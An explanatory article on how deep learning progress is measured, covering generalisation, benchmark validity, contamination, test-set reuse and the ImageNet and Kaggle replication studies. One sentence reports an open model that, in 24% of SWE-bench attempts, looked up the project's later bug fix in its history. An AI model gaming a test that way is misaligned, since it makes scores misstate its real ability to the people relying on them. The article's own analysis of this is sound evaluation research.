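# Measuring progress in deep learning, and whether benchmarks capture generalisation

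## Benchmarks, test sets and the meanings of generalisation

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which developers adjust a large network of simple calculations until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Most current chatbots and systems for image recognition and machine translation use it. Researchers track progress mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems that different groups built in different ways. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a classic benchmark: a problem that defines what the system must predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard.

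People disagree about how much a rising benchmark score proves. A system may do well on a set of questions because it has an ability that carries over to other questions, or because its training data included something very close to those questions. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. The word covers several different abilities, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different ones.

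### How a network learns from examples

LeNet-5, a network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits, is a simple example of how a neural network works. MNIST, a benchmark from 1994, contains small grey images of single digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeNet-5 takes one of these images as input and returns a score for each of the ten digits. In between, the image passes through layers of connected units called neurons. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and the weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns.

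Training starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are guesses. A loss function measures how bad each answer is. For classifiers, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this with the next few images. After ten or twenty passes through the 60,000 images, the loss stops falling much.

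A low loss on the training images proves little by itself. A program that merely stored all 60,000 images with their labels would make no mistakes on them and would have to guess at everything else, getting about nine in ten wrong. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them only for scoring. These examples form the test set, also called held-out data. The textbook definition of what they are after comes from Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. For a model f, the generalisation gap is

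Δ(f) = R(f) − R̂(f),

where R̂(f) is the average loss over the training examples and R(f) is the expected loss over everything the same source could produce. Nobody can compute R(f) directly, so the average loss on the test set stands in for it.

The simplest loss counts 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Late in its original training, LeNet-5 misclassified 0.35% of the training images and about 0.95% of the test images, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. Hardt and Recht describe a network with 1.6 million parameters, trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. It labels every training image correctly but only about 89% of the test images, a much wider gap of about 11 points. A small gap does not make a network useful, since one that guesses at random has a gap of roughly zero. Users care about the error on new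 data, and the gap measures how far the training error understates it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka explain when a test error fairly estimates that quantity. The test examples must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from a single source, and there must be enough of them. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate that the usual 95% margin for an error rate near 1% on 10,000 images is about 0.2 points either way. Even a test that meets all these conditions perfectly doesn't show how the system would perform on data from other sources.

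### Pretrained models, reasoning models and agents

The digit reader learns one task from one labelled collection. Developers of a language model instead start by pretraining it on an enormous body of text, using a loss that measures how well it predicts the next word or piece of a word. This produces a base model with broad general knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model with curated examples or rewards for good outputs, so that it follows instructions and answers questions.

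A reasoning model is trained further to produce intermediate steps before its final answer. It uses more computation to answer each question, which researchers call test-time compute. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface, to work towards a goal over many steps. The harness is the software that passes the model its inputs, stores its memory and gives it those tools (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this scaffolding).

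### Four kinds of new case

There is no agreed list of the ways a case can be new. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of language-processing research, found six main types of generalisation in the literature, including generalisation across tasks, domains and languages. Four broader categories are enough for judging most claims about benchmarks.

The mildest kind of new case is another example from the same source, and MNIST allows an unusually clean test of it. Its makers prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost for about 25 years. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the original archive and tested a version of LeNet-5 on both sets. It misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The error rate was slightly higher on the recovered images, which no researcher could have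 tuned a method to, but the network still classified about 99% of them correctly.

Generalisation is harder when the test data come from a different source than the training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. The archive behind MNIST contains an example. Census Bureau employees wrote the original training digits, and high school students wrote the original test digits, which were substantially harder to read. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups so that training and test images would resemble each other, so the new split no longer tested whether a system trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students'.

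Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, measured how much a shift in the test data can reduce accuracy. They altered the MNIST test images in 15 ways, including blur, fog, rotation and a superimposed zigzag, and kept each alteration mild enough for a person to read the digit. A small network from the same family as LeNet-5 classified 99.22% of the clean images correctly, but only 91.21% of the altered ones on average, and 56.33% when the digit was simply moved within the frame. Mu and Gilmer had chosen alterations that networks handle badly, so the average does not estimate the loss of accuracy under everyday conditions. Further training on moved digits brought accuracy on them back to 99.07%, so the network had only lacked examples of them. But training on all but one of a longer list of 31 alterations raised accuracy on the one left out only from 90.4% to 91.7%, on average.

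The same network fails outright on a handwritten K, because its ten outputs are all digits and it cannot add an eleventh symbol without changes to the network and more training. Reading letters is a new task of a known type, since it still involves naming a handwritten symbol. Language models made this kind of novelty much easier to test, because they can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the input text, with their weights unchanged. This is called in-context learning. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies a simplified version in which every task is a linear relationship between inputs and outputs. The model trains on relationships from one part of the range of possibilities and is then tested on relationships from outside that part. Whether it can succeed depends on the nature of the shift, much as with the altered digits, except that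 here whole tasks have shifted.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes between learning a novel task from the input and recovering a task that was present in training. Both can produce the same answers, so correct answers on a supposedly new task may not show that a model learned it from the input.

That leaves tasks that the developers did not anticipate. Here the developers' knowledge matters as well as the training data, because people who know what is coming can prepare the system for it. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, built his levels of generalisation partly around this point. *Lecture 12*, part of Lambert's course on post-training, gives an extreme example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. In one game Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-made one. If the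 person who made the harness had studied the game, they did some of the anticipating, and the 97.1% is weak evidence of how the system would do on another game. The evidence would be strong if the same harness worked on games its maker had never come across.

A system can succeed at one step in this series and fail at the next, but the steps are not strictly ordered by difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged" because the same system could excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. A system that solves a hard, unfamiliar problem may still fail at an easy one with an unusual interface.

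### From MNIST to agent tasks

Benchmarks are older than deep learning. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers, and Highleyman mailed copies to other researchers on punched cards. Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs used 40 of the writers for training and 10 for testing, which according to Hardt and Recht was perhaps the first train-test split, and reached an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation got 41.7% with the same split. Both error rates are very high by today's standards, but they can still be compared with each other because both men had the same training data.

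The practice became routine in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, began judging its speech recognition projects by their scores on shared data. MNIST followed in 1994 and ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs sorted into categories, in 2009. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet achieved the best result yet on ImageNet and helped to start the current wave of deep learning. MNIST is now saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, and Freiesleben and Zezulka call it essentially "solved".

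The standard procedure with MNIST and ImageNet was to train a network from scratch on the supplied training set and then evaluate it on the test set. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, treats this procedure as the foundation of traditional benchmarking. Because everyone trained on the same examples, a better score was evidence of a better method, or at least of more computation or more patient tuning.

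The Massive Multitask Language Understanding test, or MMLU, dropped the common training set because it was meant to measure what models had already learned in pretraining. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and used 14,079 of them as the test set. They also supplied five sample questions per subject to show a model the format, and a small set for choosing settings. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of that year, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and the roughly 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. By late 2025 the leading models scored above 90%.

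Benchmarks like MMLU gave up control over the training data. Each developer chose its own pretraining text, much of it from the internet, and students had collected the MMLU questions from free online sources. Test questions, or close copies of them, could therefore enter the training data unintentionally, a problem known as contamination. Even without contamination, differences in training made scores harder to compare. In the 2020 experiments, UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% and beat a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size. Only UnifiedQA had extra training on other question-answering datasets, so the two scores were not simply a ranking of designs. An outsider can check which kind of new case an MNIST test image is, but usually cannot tell whether an MMLU question is new to a commercial model at all.

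Lambert divides the years since 2022 into eras, each with benchmarks that reflect what developers were training for at the time, and each ending with those benchmarks saturated. Tests of chat and general knowledge were followed by hard mathematics, science and coding problems for reasoning models, and then by agent tasks that require finished work. In SWE-bench, models repair real software. GDPval uses tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years in their industries. These tasks more closely resemble paid work, but the score now depends on both the model and its harness.

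Researchers have even less control over data when they test agents, which can look things up during the test. Lambert reports that one open model, in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench tasks, searched the project's stored history for the later change that fixed the bug. More careful handling of training data would not have prevented this. Developers also do not disclose which public benchmarks they used to guide training.

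When a new model sets a record, three questions therefore remain. Did the system improve, or did the training data, the harness or the computing budget change instead? Does it generalise, and to which of the four kinds of new case? Is the result evidence of general intelligence, which would have to cover tasks that nobody prepared the system for?

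## Deciding what a benchmark score is supposed to show

People usually cite a benchmark score to support a broader claim, such as that a model can reason or that it understands language. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that claim. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait like personality directly, so they infer it from answers to questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the benchmark. The same score can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one.

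### From phenomenon to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain with four parts. The phenomenon is the ability researchers want to measure, the task is what the model has to do, the metric turns the model's answers into a number, and the claim is what someone concludes from that number.

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from 2021, is a simple example. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer short word problems. A typical problem might be "A baker makes 24 rolls, sells a third of them and bakes 10 more. How many rolls are there now?" The metric is exact match, so the model gets the point only if its final answer is 26. The claim might be that one model reasons better than another.

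The link between phenomenon and task is weak if the problems also require other skills. A model could miss the baker problem because it misread "a third of them" or subtracted badly. GSM8K's creators attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic slips. Bean and colleagues would build the calculation into the benchmark, so that every model gets the same help. The link also fails if a model has seen the problems before and does not need to reason. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adds that small changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift scores drastically.

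A metric can misjudge how well a model does a task. Exact match checks only the final answer, so a model can make two errors that cancel out and still get full marks. It can also mark every sensible answer wrong, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found with bAbI, a question-answering benchmark, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. The benchmark's instructions asked for a single word, but the expected answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". Of the 53 models they tested, 47 scored zero on all 52. Exact match worked better on GSM8K, where their results closely matched those of an earlier study that used different prompts.

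The last link fails when the claim is broader than the task. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they think any conclusion about "logical reasoning" needs more explanation. More generally, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measures directly.

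### Four kinds of evidence

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it is meant to measure. Repeating a test therefore does not establish its validity, so researchers look for several other kinds of evidence.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest whose questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, because students sit it without a calculator. A benchmark made only of these questions would therefore be a poor test of calculation with large numbers, where language models have made more mistakes.

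Predictive validity is how well scores predict performance later or in another setting. A benchmark of medical exam questions has predictive validity if models that score higher on it also help doctors more in practice. Checking this requires measuring that help separately.

Convergent validity means that a benchmark's results agree with those of other tests of the same phenomenon. Discriminant validity means that its results agree less with those of tests of different phenomena. For example, two mathematics benchmarks should rank models in nearly the same order, and their rankings should agree less with those from a test of social bias.

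Desai and colleagues checked for both. They ran their 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable, and labelled each of the rest by the concept its makers meant it to measure. They then calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. Reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K, agreed well with one another, which is convergent evidence. But they agreed about equally well with knowledge benchmarks, so the scores did not separate reasoning from knowledge. Among safety benchmarks, different tests of refusal, or of bias, often ranked the models in unrelated orders. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of bad design, since a word like "bias" may cover several distinct things.

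BBQ, a bias benchmark, appears to measure reasoning more than bias. In one item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct response is that the question is not answerable. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy rankings of models resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format also predicted agreement between benchmarks' rankings more strongly than a shared concept did.

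Reasoning and knowledge scores can be correlated even if they measure separate abilities. Stronger models in a mixed group tend to do better at everything, just as older children have both longer legs and larger vocabularies. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor from their comparison. Kearns warns that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores often just track model size.

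Tests of validity can also conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies two to the same economic benchmarks. One examines the structure of the scores, and the other checks whether several measures of ability predict a benchmark's results better than a single general index does. The two lead to opposite conclusions, so anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test they used.

### How often benchmark makers check

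Bean and colleagues reviewed how well published benchmarks handle these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

The reviewers found a definition of the phenomenon in 78.2% of the articles. According to the main text, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The counts in the appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, put the share slightly above half. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% included any questions chosen at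 random from a defined range. The reviewers found some link to a more realistic setting in 31.2% of articles, but in most of these the link was only that they judged the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 articles compared their results with results from a more realistic setting.

Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A score of 90% on a 1,000-question test has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points either way. Without a margin of error, readers can't easily tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

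These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.317 on whether a definition was contested, 0.122 on the sampling method, and 0.073 on whether the paper defined its phenomenon at all. On that last question, the two reviewers gave the same yes or no answer only 54% of the time, so the 78.2% is a rough impression at best. Whether a paper includes a statistical test is less a matter of judgement, but Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for it. Their sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

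### Whether a benchmark can measure general ability

Most of these faults have remedies, such as clearer definitions and better sampling. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no remedy can support the broadest claims. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Each room holds one kind of thing, such as carrots, and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues think a benchmark for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" has the same problem, because any dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context, and so cannot stand for an ability that has no such limits.

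They support this with two benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet. The makers of GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, gathered 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then narrowed them down largely for practical reasons, such as licensing and awkward formats. The final eight or nine tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, and left out how context changes what a sentence conveys. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, later described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Companies still made sweeping claims based on such scores. In January 2021 Microsoft called its model's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI".

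Raji and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using benchmarks, but for concrete tasks with a clear scope. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time to see what each contributes.

A finite sample can still be useful. A poll of 1,000 people can describe the opinions of millions, and the error rate on the 10,000 official MNIST digits was a fairly good guide to the error rate on the 50,000 recovered ones. Both samples work because somebody can say which population they represent. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, so nobody can draw a representative sample of them. The argument that a score on a fixed dataset cannot establish general ability is therefore convincing for language understanding, though it does not show that a system lacks that ability.

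One reply is that a benchmark can be useful without measuring any ability, if it ranks models correctly. Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks", because ImageNet rankings carry over to other datasets even though accuracy figures do not. Li's phrase about the entire world of objects would then be an exaggeration that did little harm to the research, since engineers could still use ImageNet to find out which of two network designs was better.

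Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* explains that defenders and critics of benchmarks are arguing about different uses. Defenders use a benchmark as a compass, which only has to show which models are better, while critics attack it as a certificate, whose scores must be meaningful in themselves. Using a benchmark as a compass still requires evidence, especially for commercial language models, which do not share training data as the ImageNet designs did. Desai and colleagues' findings give mixed support to this use. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models consistently even though they do not separate the two abilities, but safety benchmarks that share a label often rank models differently.

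### What each conclusion assumes

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to settle such disputes case by case. They write the reasoning as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion. The scores support the conclusion only together with the assumptions, and broader conclusions need more of them.

| Conclusion | Assumptions |
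|---|---|
| The model would do as well on new examples from the same source | The test examples are independent of the model, come independently from one source, and are numerous enough |
| It would do as well on related benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data sources, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
| It is this good at the task in general | The test captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its full range, and the metric reflects success |
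| The best score so far is close to the best possible | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful, and they include the relevant information |
| People should use the model for some purpose | The rule for choosing it reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

ImageNet does fairly well on the first row. On the second, it fails for accuracy but passes for rankings. Its metric is a problem on the third, because the usual rule gave a model five guesses per image. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as a success, although four of them are absurd.

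Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In a 2017 contest, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds in the United States. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for grades was 0.19. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this doesn't show such outcomes are unpredictable, because the data covered only 4,242 families and left out relevant facts, such as one child's strong support network outside the immediate family. Similarly, a model's failure on a benchmark doesn't by itself prove that deep learning can't do the task.

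The last row depends on the use. Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that telling whether a mushroom is safe to eat may require 99% or more.

For claims about an ability such as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two requirements to those in the first three rows. There has to be a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test has to include the kinds of behaviour that the theory connects with that ability. They think these requirements are hard to meet for language models, because it is still unclear how the models work internally and whether human thought is a good comparison.

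### Checking the claim that a model reasons better

Suppose model B solves 94% of 1,000 GSM8K problems, model A solves 92%, and B's developer announces that B reasons better. To assess such a claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka propose stating the conclusion, listing its assumptions, looking for evidence for and against them, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. Combining these steps with some of the practical advice from Bean and colleagues gives a short checklist.

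1. Say what "reasons better" means. It could refer to school arithmetic, mathematical proof, legal argument or all of these, and GSM8K tests only the first directly.
2. Compare the lead with the margin of error. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 2.2 points, so a lead of 2 could be luck. Both models answered the same problems, so a comparison problem by problem may give a more precise result.
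3. Make sure that both models had the same instructions and the same access to a calculator, and look for signs that either had seen the problems in training.
4. Read some of the answers. Wrong ones may come from misreading or formatting, and right ones may follow from faulty steps.
5. Reword the problems and change the names and numbers. If B's lead disappears, it depended on the original wording or figures.
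6. Try other reasoning benchmarks with different answer formats, and some knowledge benchmarks. If B is just as far ahead on knowledge, it may be a better model overall with no special advantage in reasoning.
7. Narrow the claim to match the results. If B stays ahead on the altered problems but nobody has tried other kinds of reasoning, the developer can say that B solves more school word problems than A.

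## Testing on held-out data and reusing the same test

The most modest claim a test score can support is that the model would do about as well on new examples from the same source. This claim has a firm statistical guarantee, but only if the developer fixes the model before seeing any test results. In practice, researchers try thousands of models on the same public test sets and use each score to decide what to try next. In theory, this reuse could have made the test sets useless long ago, but when researchers checked, they found it had done surprisingly little harm.

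### One model and one test

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all the examples from some source correctly. Its accuracy on n independently drawn test examples is an estimate of p, and the typical size of the error in that estimate is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is 0.3 percentage points for a model that scores 90% on 10,000 test examples, and about 1.8 points for one that scores 80% on 500. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the second model's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

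### Many models fixed in advance

Testing many models and reporting the best one makes luck a bigger problem. If someone flips each of 1,000 fair coins ten times, at least one will probably land heads every time. In the same way, the top scorer among 1,000 models probably owes part of its score to chance.

Two standard results limit how large this effect can be. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single model. It puts the probability that the test error differs from the true error by more than ε at no more than 2exp(−2ε²n). The union bound extends this to many models, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two for k models:

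Pr(at least one test error is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin that holds for all k models at once with 95% confidence. With 10,000 test examples, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm.

Even these margins are usually wider than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any level of accuracy. On the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers normally use for testing, the formula allows about 550 models if every score must be within 1 point of the truth. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) raised that limit to 257,397 by calculating the probabilities more exactly for models with a typical accuracy of 75.6%.

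### Choosing models after seeing scores

The union bound requires a list of models that does not depend on the test set. Research rarely meets this condition, because teams reuse the test set. A team changes a setting, keeps the change if the test score goes up, and builds the next model on top of it. Each new model then depends on earlier scores, and therefore on which examples happened to be in the test set. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, because the choice of model depended on the test examples.

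To show how much damage reusing the same test can do, Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a contest in which every label is 0 or 1. Participants upload a list of guesses and see its score.

1. The attacker submits k random lists.
2. The attacker keeps the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. For each example, the attacker takes the majority vote of the kept lists and submits the result.

Each kept list agrees, by chance, with slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 500 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels, the final score would be about 58%, by a rough calculation. The attacker has still learned nothing that would help with a new example. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard, the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

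The inflation from this attack grows like √(k/n), whereas for models fixed in advance the error grows only like √(log k/n). Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the first by ten and the second by about 1.4. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst case is milder when there are many possible labels. This helps ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

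### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm protects a leaderboard by revealing less. The organiser chooses a step size η, the smallest improvement worth announcing, and starts with an infinitely bad best error. For each submission, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the submission's error on the test set.
2. If this is lower than the published best by more than η, it rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
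3. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

Suppose η is 1 percentage point and a team's first three submissions have errors of 20.3%, 19.6% and 18.7%. The team sees 20%, then 20% again, then 19%. It doesn't learn that its second submission was slightly better than its first, so it cannot build on a difference that may be pure luck.

The published error can improve only about 1/η times, or about 100 times in this example, which limits how many different histories of feedback a team could see. The proof uses this to limit the number of models the team could end up submitting, so that the union bound can cover all of them. For a suitable η, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions, k, again appears only inside a logarithm.

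This guarantee covers only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt gave up on accurate scores for every submission because, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can provide them for many more than n² submissions chosen in this way. They also designed a version that uses a statistical test to set the step size. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so the protection would have made little difference to honest participants.

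Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a related method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An algorithm checks whether an analyst's result from the training data also holds on the hidden data. If the two figures are close, the algorithm only confirms that they are. If they are far apart, it returns a figure with random noise added. The analyst learns so little about the hidden examples that the same set can be reused for a huge number of questions, as long as the results don't fail the check too often.

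### New images for old benchmarks

For about a decade, researchers tuned models on the public CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images without protections like these. To find out how much harm this had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images. They drew the images from the same larger collection as the originals, matched the mix of keywords (the most common one for the airplane class, for example, was "stealth bomber"), and followed the original instructions for choosing images. They tested 30 models on the new set, and accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of deep networks.

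The team extended the work to ImageNet a year later. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, the photo site behind the original test set, and again hired online workers to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Some of the 65 or so models they ranked show the pattern:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
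|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

All the models lost a lot of accuracy, but their order hardly changed. A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Since both slopes are above 1, each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

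### Reuse or harder images

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's two error rates into three parts. If S is the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the sources they represent, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test images. The second is the effect of distribution shift, meaning any systematic difference between the old and new images. The third is chance, which should rarely exceed 1 point with 10,000 new images, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

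Later models led earlier ones by more on the new images than on the old ones. If models had been heavily tuned to the old images, that lead should have shrunk, because later models had more opportunity to benefit from the tuning.

Recht and colleagues found direct evidence that small differences between images affect accuracy. The workers who checked the labels looked at grids of photographs and clicked on those that showed a given object, such as a particular breed of dog. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers picked each photograph, then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images. In the set closest to the original, workers picked the average image 73% of the time, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. In a second set, the figure was 85%, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. In the set of the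 most often picked images, it was 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

A choice that most benchmark makers would consider minor therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. This shows that slightly harder images can cause a drop as large as the one observed, but it does not prove that they caused all of it. In a small test on CIFAR-10, the new images were not noticeably harder for people.

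A simple model shows why harder images might leave the ranking alone. Suppose each model j has a skill s_j, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under the assumptions that Recht and colleagues make, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s_j − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. A higher μ lowers every model's accuracy, but a more skilled model still comes out ahead. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, and real models could break the pattern if they had different strengths on different kinds of images.

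Their experiment cannot rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would not change the models' order or make later models lose more than earlier ones. Ruling this out requires new examples from exactly the same source as the old ones. The recovered MNIST digits come close to that, and the error rate on them was only about a quarter of a percentage point higher.

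### What happened in 120 competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, runs this kind of test on a large scale. It usually divides each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores during the contest, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. Because the split is random, the two parts should be equally hard, so a gap between the scores suggests an effect of reuse.

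*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was within 2 points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. The scores matched closely even in a contest with 35,247 submissions.

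Five competitions had larger gaps, but all five had other problems. One did not have a truly random split, three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer, and the fifth had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

They did find signs of mild harm. Gaps too large to be due to chance were more common than expected, especially among the top 10% of submissions, although the effect there was typically below 1 point. Kaggle's participants also knew that a hidden test would decide the winner, which gave them a reason not to chase the public score. Developers have less reason to avoid chasing it when only the public score counts.

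### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. If they only look at whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they take little information from the test set.

Mania and colleagues argue that similarity between models can make it safer to reuse a test set. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about the same image. This would happen for about 62% of images if the models made their mistakes independently, but the actual figure was 85%. When two models fail on the same images, the test tends to overstate or understate the accuracy of both, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading score. Accounting for this similarity quadrupled the number of models that Mania and colleagues calculated ImageNet could safely test. That calculation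 assumes the models were fixed in advance, but they also prove that similarity can help when researchers choose models after seeing scores, if the models are similar enough.

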